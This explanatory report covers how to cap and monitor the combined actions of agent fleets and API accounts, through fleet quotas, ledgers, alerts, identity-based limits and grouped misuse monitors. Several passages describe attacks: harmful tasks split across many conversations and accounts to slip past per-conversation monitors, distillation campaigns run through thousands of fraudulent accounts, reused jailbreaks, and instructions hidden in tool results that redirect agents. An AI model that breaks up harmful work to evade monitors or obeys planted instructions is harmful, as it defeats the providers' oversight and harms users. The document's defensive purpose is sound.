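Differences between weekdays are one common cause. If Mondays bring 10% more complaints, an ordinary Monday has 880 refunds and looks suspicious next to an average of 800. If Fridays bring 10% fewer, the 50 agents raise Friday's total from 720 to 820, which looks normal. Comparing each day with the same day in earlier weeks removes most of this problem, but it doesn't help with unpredictable events, such as a courier losing a day's parcels.

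The company should therefore use whole past days to set the threshold for the total. Simulating 200 independent agents would give too low a threshold. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) follows the same rule with weeks of chat traffic. Shuffling accounts between weeks would remove the coordination among ordinary users, which a detector has to tolerate.

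### Grouping related requests

A fleet total shows that refunds are up but not which agents are responsible. To find them, the company can look for something the extra refunds have in common. If the 100 extra refunds a day go to the same 20 bank accounts, each account receives an average of five a day, and counting refunds by recipient reveals the pattern whichever agents issued them.

Requests to a language model often have no recipient to count. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group them by meaning instead. In their monitor, a language model first scores each request, together with the conversation before it, from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it is. The monitor then converts the text into a vector and compares that vector with the average vector of each existing group. The request joins the most similar group, or starts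 a new one if no group is similar enough. For each group, the monitor keeps a list of the most suspicious requests from all accounts, without duplicates.

Most requests then go ahead. The monitor sends a request to a language model for a second review if the request itself scored fairly high, or if moderate signals have accumulated in its group. To detect accumulation, it adds up the group's *k* highest scores and checks whether the sum exceeds a threshold. If *k* is 5 and the threshold is 2, five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.45, add up to 2.25 and trigger a review, even if the provider would never act on a single score of 0.45. The reviewing model reads the group's evidence together and decides whether to refuse the newest request.

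Comparing each request with every earlier conversation would take too long, but comparing it with a much smaller number of group averages is quick. Brown and colleagues report negligible extra delay for about 99% of traffic. Most of the remaining requests have to wait for the second review.

To test the monitor, the researchers split cyberattack tasks into parts and hid them among harmless conversations with coding and web agents. The harmless conversations outnumbered the harmful ones by 10 to one or 100 to one, so a stream with 272 harmful conversations could contain 27,200 harmless ones. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test with five samples of harmless traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, and a harmless conversation counted as a false alarm if the monitor refused any request in it. They compared the results with those of a monitor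 that used the same language model but read one conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Grouped | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouped, more sensitive settings | 85.0% | 4.30% |

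To catch as many attacks as the grouped monitor did on its more sensitive settings, the ordinary monitor needed a false-alarm rate of 9.01%.

Grouping also cut detection time by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4, when there were 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. This measure counts a missed attack at its full length, so part of the gain comes from missing fewer attacks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that monitors were poor at flagging misuse at the right moment even when a task was divided within one conversation, though they recognised such conversations well.

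Brown and colleagues say that the advantage of grouping narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large. The table shows this narrowing less clearly than it shows the fall in attacks caught. The grouped monitor leads by about 11 percentage points with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and by between 6 and 12 points with 10, although the false-alarm rates differ. A real provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and when misuse is that rare, most alarms are false. Even in the test, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means refusing something in about 400 of the 27,200 harmless conversations, which is more than the 272 harmful conversations in the stream.

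Six testers with full access to the monitor then spent two months trying to defeat it, and the researchers used the testers' findings to improve it. The monitor also turned out to catch repeated jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards. People tend to reuse variants of the same jailbreak under different accounts, so the evidence accumulates in one group. The researchers concede that an attacker who works hard to disguise the requests can still complete part of a task.

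### Honest users who look coordinated

Students with the same homework deadline send similar questions, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. Khilar argues that such groups limit what any monitor can detect, because a campaign can be detected only if it looks more unusual than every honest group active that week.

He tested this on real chat logs, adding simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts collected answers for training another model. Tests of individual accounts caught almost nothing. On 17 weeks of data not used in the design, group detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2% of the cases without a campaign. In the earlier development data, almost all the accounts in the groups one detector flagged were campaign accounts, but those groups included only 12% to 31% of the campaign accounts. Investigators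 could start from the flagged accounts but would still have to find the rest.

The same detector also flagged harmless groups. When 3 or 10 accounts worked through a set of maths problems to evaluate a model, the detector raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as for a real campaign. Automatically suspending every flagged group would therefore also suspend customers who were only testing the product.

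The campaigns were also unusually large relative to the traffic. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored at one time. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that combined a usable false-alarm rate with a good chance of detection. The refund example also favors detection, because the 50 agents are a quarter of the fleet. In a fleet of 10,000 agents, the total would have a standard deviation of 200 refunds, so the extra 100 would be half a standard deviation.

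Other evidence can make up for this. When Khilar gave his method 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the full set. He had also given it the campaign's size and set the thresholds using the test data, so a provider should expect to find a smaller share. Still, a few accounts linked by a shared payment card could lead investigators to many accounts without that link.

### How Anthropic found coordinated accounts

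Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to distill Claude, which means training other models on its answers. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account over the whole period.

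Anthropic linked the accounts through their IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent traffic at coordinated times. A single prompt, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst, could look harmless. The pattern became clear when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

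Banning the accounts did not always end a campaign. In its later report, Anthropic describes a campaign attributed to Alibaba that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

A lower limit on each account would have made this campaign harder without necessarily stopping it. At the peak, each account handled up to about 860 exchanges a day. With a daily limit of 100, the same volume would have required 30,000 accounts, but Anthropic had already found one network running more than 20,000 at once.

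### Limits tied to identity

Per-user limits work better when accounts are expensive to obtain. Suppose an account allows *L* actions a day, survives for *D* days before the provider bans it, and costs *c* to set up. If each action is worth *v* to an attacker, a new account pays for itself when:

*v* × *L* × *D* > *c*

An account that makes 100 requests a day, each worth one cent to the attacker, brings in $10 if it lasts ten days. An attacker who can set one up for $2 will keep doing so, but would lose money if an identity check raised the cost to $20. Faster detection has a similar effect, because an account that lasts only one day brings in $1, less than the $2 it cost to set up.

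Identity checks also burden honest users, so a provider may apply them only where abuse is common. Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

Lower limits for new accounts make each replacement for a banned account less useful to an attacker. If new accounts could make only 10 requests a day for their first month, an attacker who lost every account within ten days would need 300,000 active accounts to reach 3 million exchanges a day. The lower limits would also slow down honest new users, and they wouldn't apply to established accounts accessed with stolen credentials, which Anthropic says the networks used too.

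A provider can also count all activity under the same organisation or payment method together, so that fifty accounts paying with one card share one allowance. The allowance has to be large enough for a real company whose 200 employees use the same card, so the provider might start it low and raise it after checking the company. Someone with many card numbers still gets many allowances, and Anthropic found accounts that paid with stolen or virtual cards. Counting by internet address can make unrelated people share an allowance, because a whole office or university may use one address.

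Customers of the refund company can easily create extra accounts, though employees can't. A limit of three refunds a month for each customer account would let someone with ten accounts get 30. If the company instead counts refunds by the card or bank account that receives the money, ten accounts with the same payment details share a limit of three, however many support agents handle the requests. A household that shares a card might occasionally need an exception.

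None of these counters covers activity at another provider. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) reports that the companies deliberately spread their operations over several providers and platforms. A provider that receives 100,000 requests may be seeing a small part of a campaign. Providers can partly overcome this by exchanging the addresses and other signs that identify fraudulent accounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI does this and has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

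## How does a daily quota bound a whole fleet of agents?

Suppose the refund company sets a daily quota of 1,200 refunds for its whole fleet, 50% more than the usual 800. All 200 agents share this quota, so once it runs out, no agent can issue another refund that day. The token buckets allowed up to 29,800 refunds a day.

At the average size of $30, 1,200 refunds cost $36,000. But a quota on the number of refunds doesn't limit the total unless something else limits their size. With a $100 cap on each refund, 1,200 refunds could cost as much as $120,000. To keep the total within $36,000 by limiting the number of refunds, the company would have to allow only 360 a day, less than half its normal number. A daily quota of $36,000 would work better, because it holds for any mix of large and small refunds and leaves $12,000 spare on an ordinary day.

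Misuse can fit into this spare room. Forty employees could each add 10 false refunds a day without taking the fleet over 1,200.

The quota doesn't control the pace either. If all 200 agents went wrong at once and each issued a refund every ten seconds, they would use up the day's 1,200 in one minute. With token buckets, this would take ten minutes. In an example from Nylas, which provides email accounts for agents, an agent can send 200 emails a day but only 50 an hour, because a burst can use up a daily quota in minutes.

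### Midnight resets and rolling days

A quota that resets at midnight has the same fault as a fixed-window rate limiter. The agents can issue 1,200 refunds just before midnight and 1,200 just after, worth $72,000 in total. This would take two minutes if each agent issued one refund every ten seconds. Token buckets would stretch it to 70 minutes, because after the first burst each agent gains only one token every ten minutes.

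The reset may also fall during the working day. Google Cloud's *Quota policy*, which documents a product for managing requests to online services, gives midnight GMT as the default reset time for a daily quota. That is four or five in the afternoon in California, so a company there could use two full quotas in one afternoon.

A rolling quota covers a sliding 24-hour window, so no 24-hour period can contain more than 1,200 refunds. Amazon's bulk email service works this way, according to AWS's *Managing your Amazon SES sending limits*. The service also counts an email to ten people as ten emails, so a sender can't get around the quota with a long list of recipients.

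A rolling quota can block refunds for longer after a fault than one that resets at midnight. Suppose a faulty program uses all 1,200 refunds at eleven on Sunday night. Under a rolling quota, nobody can issue a refund until eleven on Monday night. With a midnight reset, employees could issue refunds on Monday morning, but if nobody had fixed the program, it could issue another 1,200 before they started work.

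### Reserving before acting

An agent that only checks the total before it acts can still take the fleet over its quota. Suppose the company has issued 1,199 refunds and two agents check at the same moment. Both find room for one more, and both pay. If all 200 agents checked at once, the total would reach 1,399.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested this fault on agents that shared a budget for model calls. The agents overspent in all 30 trials without a lock, and in none with a lock that let only one agent at a time check and update the budget. Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of budget overruns by agents, from 21 software projects. Because he searched public reports for overruns, we can tell from them that overruns recur, but not how common they are.

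The remedy is to check the quota and deduct from it in one step. Before paying, the agent's software reserves a refund in the ledger, the shared record of how much of the quota the fleet has spent or reserved. The next agent's check then includes that reservation. If the payment goes through, the software confirms the reservation, and if the payment fails, the software cancels it and frees the amount. With *C* for the confirmed amount, *R* for the reserved amount and *B* for the quota, the ledger accepts a new action of size *c* only if:

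*C* + *R* + *c* ≤ *B*

Mohammadi applies this test to several ledgers at once, one each for the agent, its workflow (a line of work that several agents may share) and the whole organisation. At the refund company, the ledgers might look like this one afternoon:

| Ledger | Quota | Confirmed | Reserved | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Courier complaints | 300 | 296 | 3 | 1 |
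| Whole company | 1,200 | 1,010 | 15 | 175 |

The agent's own ledger has room for four more refunds, but the agent can reserve only one more for a courier complaint. The software has to record each refund in all three ledgers or in none. If it recorded a refund in the agent's ledger first and then found the courier ledger full, the agent would lose one of its 12 refunds without paying anyone.

A quota also needs to cover sub-agents. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a software layer that runs agents and counts each action against the allowance of the process that performs it and of every process above it. An agent therefore can't get a larger allowance by starting sub-agents.

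Reservations are harder when the cost isn't known in advance. The company knows the size of a refund before paying it, but it can't know how long a model's reply will be. It can reserve the maximum and correct the figure afterwards, but this ties up money in the meantime. The default method in Khan's software reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. Another method came close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

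Google Cloud describes another approach for model calls, which checks the quota when a request arrives but counts the tokens only after the reply. It doesn't reserve tokens for calls in progress, so those calls can push usage over the quota. If the quota is 100,000 tokens an hour and 50 calls of 2,000 tokens each arrive together just before it is reached, usage could rise to about twice the quota.

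### When the confirmation never arrives

Sometimes the software can't tell whether a payment went through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with a budget of two payments, one for each of two agents. Agent B makes its payment. Agent A reserves the other, sends the request and gets no reply. After a timeout, the controlling program treats A as failed and returns A's reserved payment to the budget, and B uses it to make a second payment. Then A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget of two.

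Under Zhu and Wang's rule, a reservation never expires once the request may have reached the payment service. The ledger holds the amount until the service confirms the payment or proves that it didn't happen. If the service can do neither, the ledger counts the amount as permanently spent.

This conflicts with Mohammadi's suggestion to let old reservations expire when the budget runs low. Expiry is safe if the payment request never left the company. Otherwise, it recreates the three-payment fault when little budget is left to cover it.

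The stricter rule blocks some ordinary work. If the payment service breaks down and leaves 150 refunds unresolved, the company can issue 150 fewer until someone finds out whether those refunds went through. Zhu and Wang proved that their method keeps to the budget under stated assumptions and tested it by crashing programs partway through a payment. One assumption is that every payment passes through a gateway that checks the reservation, so an agent with another route to the bank would avoid the quota.

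A lost reply can also make an agent pay the same customer twice. The software can prevent this by giving each refund an idempotency key, an identifier that must stay the same on every attempt so that the payment service can recognise a repeat. Nylas accepts such keys for emails and returns the original result if the same key arrives again within an hour. But the sample code in its guide creates a new key each time the agent calls the sending function, so an agent that called the function again after a lost reply would send a second email.

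### Counting on several servers

Large services often handle requests on several servers. If the servers don't share their counts, four servers that each enforce a quota of 1,200 refunds can allow 4,800 in total. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes the same problem with network traffic, where ten data centres that each enforce the full limit can together carry ten times that limit.

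A common compromise is for each server to keep a local count and exchange totals with the others every few seconds. To find the worst overshoot, let *S* be the number of servers and *A* the number of refunds that agents request between two exchanges, spread evenly over the servers. Let *m* be the number left in the quota at the last exchange. Each server can approve up to *m* refunds, since it has no record yet of the others' approvals, but it receives only *A*/*S* requests. The overshoot is greatest when *m* equals *A*/*S*. Every server then approves everything it receives, so *A* refunds go through when there was room for *A*/*S*:

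maximum overshoot = *A* − *A*/*S* = *A*(1 − 1/*S*)

If the customer has chosen to share counts, Google Cloud's product exchanges them every ten seconds by default. The refund company normally issues about 100 refunds an hour, so it would rarely overshoot the quota by even one. If all 200 agents issued a refund every ten seconds, *A* would be 200 and four servers could overshoot by 150, for a total of 1,350 refunds. The company could allow for this by setting the quota at 1,050.

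Faster payments make the overshoot larger. If each agent could issue a refund every second, *A* would be 2,000 and the overshoot could reach 1,500, more than the quota itself. The token buckets would reduce *A* to about 1,000 and the overshoot to 750, because each agent can use only five saved tokens in ten seconds.

The alternative is strict coordination, in which every server updates one shared count before approving anything. Google Cloud recommends this setting when no request may exceed the quota, but warns that it can slow the service down. For the refund company, an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a refund takes ten seconds. The more serious problem is that the company can't issue any refunds while its servers can't reach the shared count, unless it accepts that refunds may exceed the quota. By default, TokenOps allows a small overshoot to avoid the delay.

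The bookkeeping takes very little time. Mohammadi measured 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm an action across three levels of ledger, on one machine with everything in memory. A working ledger would also have to save each change to disk and coordinate with other machines if the company used several.

A single counter may not be strict either. Microsoft's *Advanced request throttling with Azure API Management* explains that the product uses a separate rate-limit counter for each regional gateway but one global counter for quotas. The service may still handle requests for a short time after a quota runs out if the underlying machines restart.

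Servers can avoid both the delay and the overshoot if each one holds part of the quota. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) describes this as escrow. With four servers, each gets 300 refunds and can approve them without contacting the others. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) uses escrow in a counter that stays within its bound even though each server acts independently. But if work is uneven and one server receives half of an ordinary day's 800 refunds, it refuses 100 of them while the fleet is still well below its quota. Servers can transfer unused shares, but only while they are in contact.

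Zhu and Wang show that the only safe way to keep using a shared quota during a network failure is to divide it beforehand. If two servers lose contact and both are allowed to issue the last refund, neither can tell whether the other already has. The company must either assign that refund to one server in advance or hold it until the connection returns.

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price jump

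Mohammadi's simulation compares separate limits for each agent with one budget shared by all of them. It models the 50 purchasing agents that all react to one supplier's price jump. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, but a typical order is about $15,000. On average the company can recover three quarters of an order's value, and it tolerates a total loss of up to $250,000 over a trading day.

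The simulated day has 1,000 steps. An agent normally has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step, but the price jump raises this to 5% for 50 steps. The fleet therefore makes about 125 proposals during the jump and about 24 in the rest of the day. One version of the company limits only the size and rate of each agent's orders. The other also reserves 52% of each order's value from a shared $250,000 budget before the order is placed, and 95% of losses stay below that level.

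In 300 runs, the version with only local limits overspent every time, and its losses averaged 2.4 times the tolerance. The version with the shared budget never overspent, though with 300 runs the true chance of overspending could still be as high as 1.3%. Its losses averaged just under half the tolerance, because the budget charged 52% for orders that lost 25% on average.

With local limits alone, ten agents stayed within the $250,000 loss tolerance, 200 exceeded it by a factor of 9.7 and 1,000 by a factor of 48. Losses rose in proportion to the number of agents, but Mohammadi kept the tolerance fixed. The last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a company with 20 times as many purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger loss. Still, the shared budget held at every fleet size without any change to the limits on individual agents.

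Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker, which halts every agent once observed losses reach the tolerance. When losses were reported instantly, they ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When reports were delayed by 50 steps, as long as the burst itself, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with local limits alone. The refund company would have the same problem if it learned of refunds only from the next morning's bank statement.

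In another test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million by splitting it into small transfers. Local limits let the full amount through. The shared budget capped the total at $459,000, however small the transfers were, and limiting each participant to 5% of the budget reduced the total to $200,000.

The results depended heavily on the size of the budget and the accuracy of the charges:

| Change to the shared budget | Result |
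|---|---|
| Half the tolerance | 93% of routine orders went ahead |
| Equal to the tolerance | All routine orders before the price jump went ahead, and 14% of those during it |
| Twice the tolerance | Up to 33% of runs overspent |
| Charges at half the correct level | 32% of runs overspent |
| Charges at four times the correct level | Only 5% of the proposed value went ahead |

Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the budget, which is why those two rows nearly match. It is safer to set charges too high than too low, because employees will complain about refused orders, whereas charges that are too low keep the ledger within its limit and are harder to notice until the losses arrive.

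A shared event can also make charges too low, even if they were correct before it. In one version, the price jump reduced the recoverable part of each order from 75% to 25%. A full budget of $250,000 covers orders worth about $481,000, so losing 75% of their value would cost $361,000. The company overspent in 59% of runs, while the ledger showed no breach. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if the system reacted almost at once. With a delay of five steps, the company still overspent in 39% of runs, and with ten steps the correction made no difference.

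The budget held up ordinary work mostly after the burst, when new orders had to wait for it to refill. Letting an approver release up to 50 more actions in each period restored 93% of this later work but added $75,000 of exposure, which the system recorded separately as approved. Sub-budgets protected other teams when one workflow went wrong. Those teams completed 48% of their work with a single ledger, and capping the faulty workflow at 60% of the budget raised this to 89%.

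The budget still refilled each period, so when an attacker spread a campaign over three periods, 72% of it went through. Adding a ledger that covered all three periods, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either blocked normal work or had no effect.

A simulation like this can show which rules bound a total, but not how often real fleets face such a burst. The agents proposed orders at random, without using language models, and Mohammadi chose the loss figures that the budget had to predict. The simulation also left out refunds to the budget, so it probably overstates how much the budget restricts ordinary work.

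Mohammadi looked for shared behaviour in 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, a planted instruction produced the same outside action in an average of 84% of the runs that contained it. This supports the idea that agents respond alike to a shared trigger. But the benchmark's designers planted the trigger, so the result doesn't support Mohammadi's claim that such bursts are the usual case.

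### Counting actions or expected losses

A plain count is easy to check. An auditor can count the refunds in the bank's records and compare the total with the quota. Nobody has to estimate what an action might cost, and an attacker can't make a refund count as less than one.

The argument for weighting by expected loss is that a fleet can do more useful work at the same risk. In Mohammadi's tests on a mix of refundable and final purchases, a budget weighted by expected loss allowed 1.8 times as much value as a cap on the purchases' face value. It allowed 1.7 times as much as the best cap that ignored the differences between purchases. The advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types of purchase became more alike.

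Suppose the refund company also gives store credit and can usually cancel 80% of it when something goes wrong. The expected loss on a $30 credit is $6, so a quota of $36,000 in expected losses allows either 1,200 refunds of $30 or 6,000 credits. If customers start spending the credit within minutes, the company can no longer cancel it, and 6,000 credits cost $180,000. A quota of 1,200 on refunds and credits together would limit the loss to $36,000.

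Attackers can also manipulate the weights. When colluding agents in Mohammadi's simulation labelled final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million, and 77% of runs overspent. His design therefore has trusted software assign each action's type, and gives any action the software can't identify the highest weight that might apply. Google Cloud's product allows a riskier arrangement, in which customers take a request's weight from the request itself. A weight of zero leaves the counter unchanged.

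The refund company is better off counting dollars at face value, because nearly every action is a refund and a dollar lost on one refund is as bad as a dollar lost on another. Weights make more sense for a fleet that handles both draft orders and signed contracts. Even then, the company running it should start with high weights and lower them only once its records show how much money it recovers.

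### Setting a budget from past runs

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) uses past runs to set a limit on harm. A scoring program rates the risk of each action from 0 to 1 before the agent takes it. The system stops the agent before the first action that scores above a threshold and hands the task to a person or an isolated environment. A lower threshold prevents more harm but interrupts more work.

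To choose the threshold, the method replays *n* recorded runs in which nothing stopped the agent. For each possible threshold, it records a loss *Lᵢ* of 1 if run *i* would have caused harm before the stop, and 0 otherwise. It then picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

(1 + *L*₁ + … + *Lₙ*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Here *α* is the acceptable share of harmful runs. The extra 1 counts the next run as harmful, which protects against a lucky sample. With 492 recorded runs and an acceptable share of 5%, the threshold may let through at most 23 harmful runs. If new runs come from the same mix as the recorded ones, the share of harmful runs will then average at most 5%, though it can be higher in a particular week.

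Yu and colleagues tested this on 984 recorded runs from each of two small models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Without a gate, 13.3% of Qwen2.5's runs and 22.5% of Qwen3's caused harm. With the gate, the average share of harmful runs stayed below the chosen budget for both models. But Qwen2.5 also finished far fewer of its tasks with the gate: about 26% with a 10% budget and about 17% with a 5% budget, compared with 43.6% without a gate. With Qwen3, a 5% budget stopped almost every run.

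Limiting the share of harmful actions may not reduce the share of harmful runs, because one harmful action is a small fraction of the actions in a long run. When Yu and colleagues set the threshold by the share of harmful actions instead of harmful runs, only 2.7% of Qwen2.5's actions were harmful on average, but 13.3% of its runs still caused harm, the same as with no gate.

The full method, G-CARB, also selects which earlier records the scoring program reads, by tracing links between private data and outgoing actions. Agents finished more tasks this way than when the program read everything, but a random selection of the same size did about as well. Tracing links helped only in examples the researchers had constructed. The researchers also had no independent check on the rules that decided which runs counted as harmful.

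Unlike a fleet quota, this budget limits the expected share of harmful runs, so the number of harmful runs still grows with the fleet. If the refund company's agents complete 800 runs a day, a 1% limit allows an average of up to eight harmful runs a day. The method can give different kinds of harm different weights, but the main experiment counted every harmful run as 1, however much harm it did.

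The company could adapt the method by treating each past day as one run and testing which quota would have kept harmful days rare. But *α* can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1), so with 50 recorded days, the strongest possible guarantee would be one harmful day in 51, or about one every ten weeks. That guarantee would no longer hold if attackers changed their methods, but a strictly enforced quota of $36,000 would still stop payments at that amount.

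## When should a threshold send an alert, and when should it stop the agents?

A hard limit blocks every action beyond its threshold, while an alert only notifies someone and lets the agents continue. The refund company's quota of 1,200 refunds a day is a hard limit, so when it runs out, honest employees have to stop along with whoever caused the problem. An earlier alert gives the company a chance to stop only the faulty agents, provided someone has time to act on it.

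### How early an alert must come

Suppose the fleet issues *v* refunds an hour and people need a time *τ* to respond. The fleet issues another *vτ* refunds while they do so. With a quota of *Q*, the alert must therefore come no later than:

alert level = *Q* − *vτ*

The response time includes any delay in the count, the time until someone reads the alert, and the time it takes to find the cause and halt the right agents. If this takes 30 minutes and the fleet issues 160 refunds an hour, as on a busy morning, the alert can be sent as late as the 1,120th refund. If all 200 agents go wrong and each issues six refunds an hour, the rate its token bucket allows as it refills, the fleet issues 1,200 an hour and the alert must be sent by the 600th refund.

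Even an alert at 600 refunds can come too late, because each bucket may also hold five saved tokens, and the fleet can use all 1,000 of them within a minute. In that case, the alert goes out after about 30 seconds and the quota runs out about ten minutes later. No alert level can guarantee people half an hour's warning, because the buckets allow up to 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 refunds in any 30 minutes, which is more than the quota.

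The company therefore needs a limit on the fleet's burst as well. Suppose all the agents also share one token bucket that holds *b* = 100 tokens and gains *r* = 300 an hour. The most they can issue during the response time is *b* + *rτ*, so:

alert level = *Q* − (*b* + *rτ*) = 1,200 − (100 + 150) = 950

An ordinary day's 800 refunds stay below this level. On the day the courier loses its parcels, the agents would need to issue about 500 refunds an hour, and the shared bucket would start to delay legitimate refunds after half an hour.

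### Alerts on the speed of spending

An alert at 950 may come hours after a fault begins. Engineers who run online services have a similar problem with their error budget, the share of requests that may fail over a month. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* (service-level objectives, such as a target that 99.9% of requests succeed) explains that it isn't practical to wait until the budget is gone, and recommends alerts on the burn rate, the speed at which failures use up the budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly until the end of the month.

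The method comes from Google's site reliability workbook. It measures the burn rate over a long window and a short one, and sends an alert only if both are above the threshold. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* gives a formula for that threshold:

burn-rate threshold = (length of period × share of budget used) / length of long window

An alert that fires when one hour uses 2% of a 30-day (720-hour) budget has a burn-rate threshold of 720 × 0.02 = 14.4. The short window is one twelfth of the one-hour long window, or five minutes.

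Neither figure suits a daily quota. Two percent of 1,200 is 24 refunds, and the company issues about 100 in an ordinary hour. An even pace over 24 hours would be 50 refunds an hour, so a burn rate of 14.4 means 720 an hour, and the fleet would have used 60% of the quota before the alert came. The company has to choose its own shares, for example:

| Long window | Share of quota | Refunds needed | Short window | Refunds needed |
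|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | 240 | 5 minutes | 20 |
| 4 hours | 60% | 720 | 20 minutes | 60 |

Suppose the fleet issues 100 refunds between nine and ten, and then every agent goes wrong. The shared bucket releases 100 refunds at once and five a minute after that. The one-hour count reaches 240 at 10:12, when the day's total is only 260. The fixed alert at 950 refunds would not come until 12:30, and the quota would run out at 1:20.

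The short window shows whether the problem is still happening. If an engineer stops the faulty agents at 10:30 and ordinary work resumes, the one-hour count stays above 240 until 11:00, but the five-minute count drops below 20 within two minutes and the alert ends. The long window prevents alerts about brief clusters, such as 25 refunds in the five minutes after a team meeting.

The four-hour pair catches slower problems. At a steady 190 refunds an hour from nine o'clock, the one-hour count never reaches 240, but the four-hour count reaches 720 at about 12:45, two and a half hours before the quota runs out.

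Both pairs would miss 40 refunds an hour at three in the morning, when the company normally issues almost none. To catch this, the company could send an alert when refunds reach twice the usual number for that hour, with a minimum of 20 so that two refunds at night don't wake anybody. The night-time fault would then trigger the alert after half an hour. This alert is also stricter late in the afternoon, when 60 refunds an hour might be normal and 120 would trigger it.

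### From a warning to a hard stop

There are two other responses between an alert and a hard stop. The software can slow the agents down, or hold each action until a person approves it. They differ most when nobody is watching:

| Response | What happens to the next refund | Result if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | It goes through | The fleet carries on as before |
| Slowing down | It may have to wait | The fleet reaches the same total later |
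| Human approval | It waits for a person | Refunds stop |
| Hard stop | The software refuses it | Refunds stop |

Slowing the agents down gives people time to respond. If the shared bucket's refill drops from 300 to 60 an hour once the total reaches 950, the last 250 refunds in the example above take over four hours instead of 50 minutes. But honest employees need about 100 refunds an hour on an ordinary afternoon, so they would fall behind by 40 an hour. TokenOps's switch to a cheaper model near its cap serves the same purpose for model calls.

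Approving refunds one at a time would be hard to sustain at 300 an hour, because a reviewer who spends a minute on each can handle only 60. A reviewer could instead release 100 refunds at once after checking which agents issued the day's refunds and who received them. Anthropic handles spending this way in its product for large organisations, where a member asks for more usage and an administrator, who normally sees the member's spending so far, approves or denies the request.

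AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends combining these responses in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*. Budget checks run before each call and outside the agent's control, so a manipulated prompt can't bypass them. Throttling slows all the agents as a daily budget nears its limit, while cutoffs stop individual runaway sessions, such as an agent stuck in a loop. AWS recommends requiring approval only for changes that would raise costs a lot, such as adding an expensive tool. It gives no measurements of how well this design works.

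Fastly's tutorial *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* gives each engineer a monthly budget of $400. Administrators receive a notification at $300, and at $400 the software blocks the engineer's key until the next month. A separate limit allows 500 requests a minute. Fastly advises setting the block at an amount worth interrupting someone's work for.

The $300 threshold gives less warning when spending is faster. An engineer who spends $20 a day has five working days between the warning and the block. An agent that makes 500 requests a minute at ten cents each spends $50 a minute and reaches the block two minutes after the warning. Fastly also offers token limits, which suit work where a few requests can cost a lot.

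### Which provider thresholds stop requests

AI providers use similar names for thresholds that do different things. A customer who sets a budget without checking what it does may have set only an alert.

| Threshold | What happens when spending reaches it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | OpenAI sends a notification and requests continue |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Requests fail until the next month |
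| Anthropic monthly cap for a usage tier | Requests fail until the next month |
| Anthropic limit that the customer sets | Requests fail until access resumes |
| Claude apps gateway, 75% and 95% of a cap | The developer sees a warning |
| Claude apps gateway, full cap | Requests fail until the day, week or month ends |

In each case where requests fail, someone with the authority can restore access earlier by raising the limit. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a monthly limit stops requests only if the customer turns on enforcement. Enforcement takes a moment to spread through the system, so spending can slightly exceed the limit. Enforced limits weren't always available. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an earlier description of project budgets under which requests continued after a project exceeded its budget.

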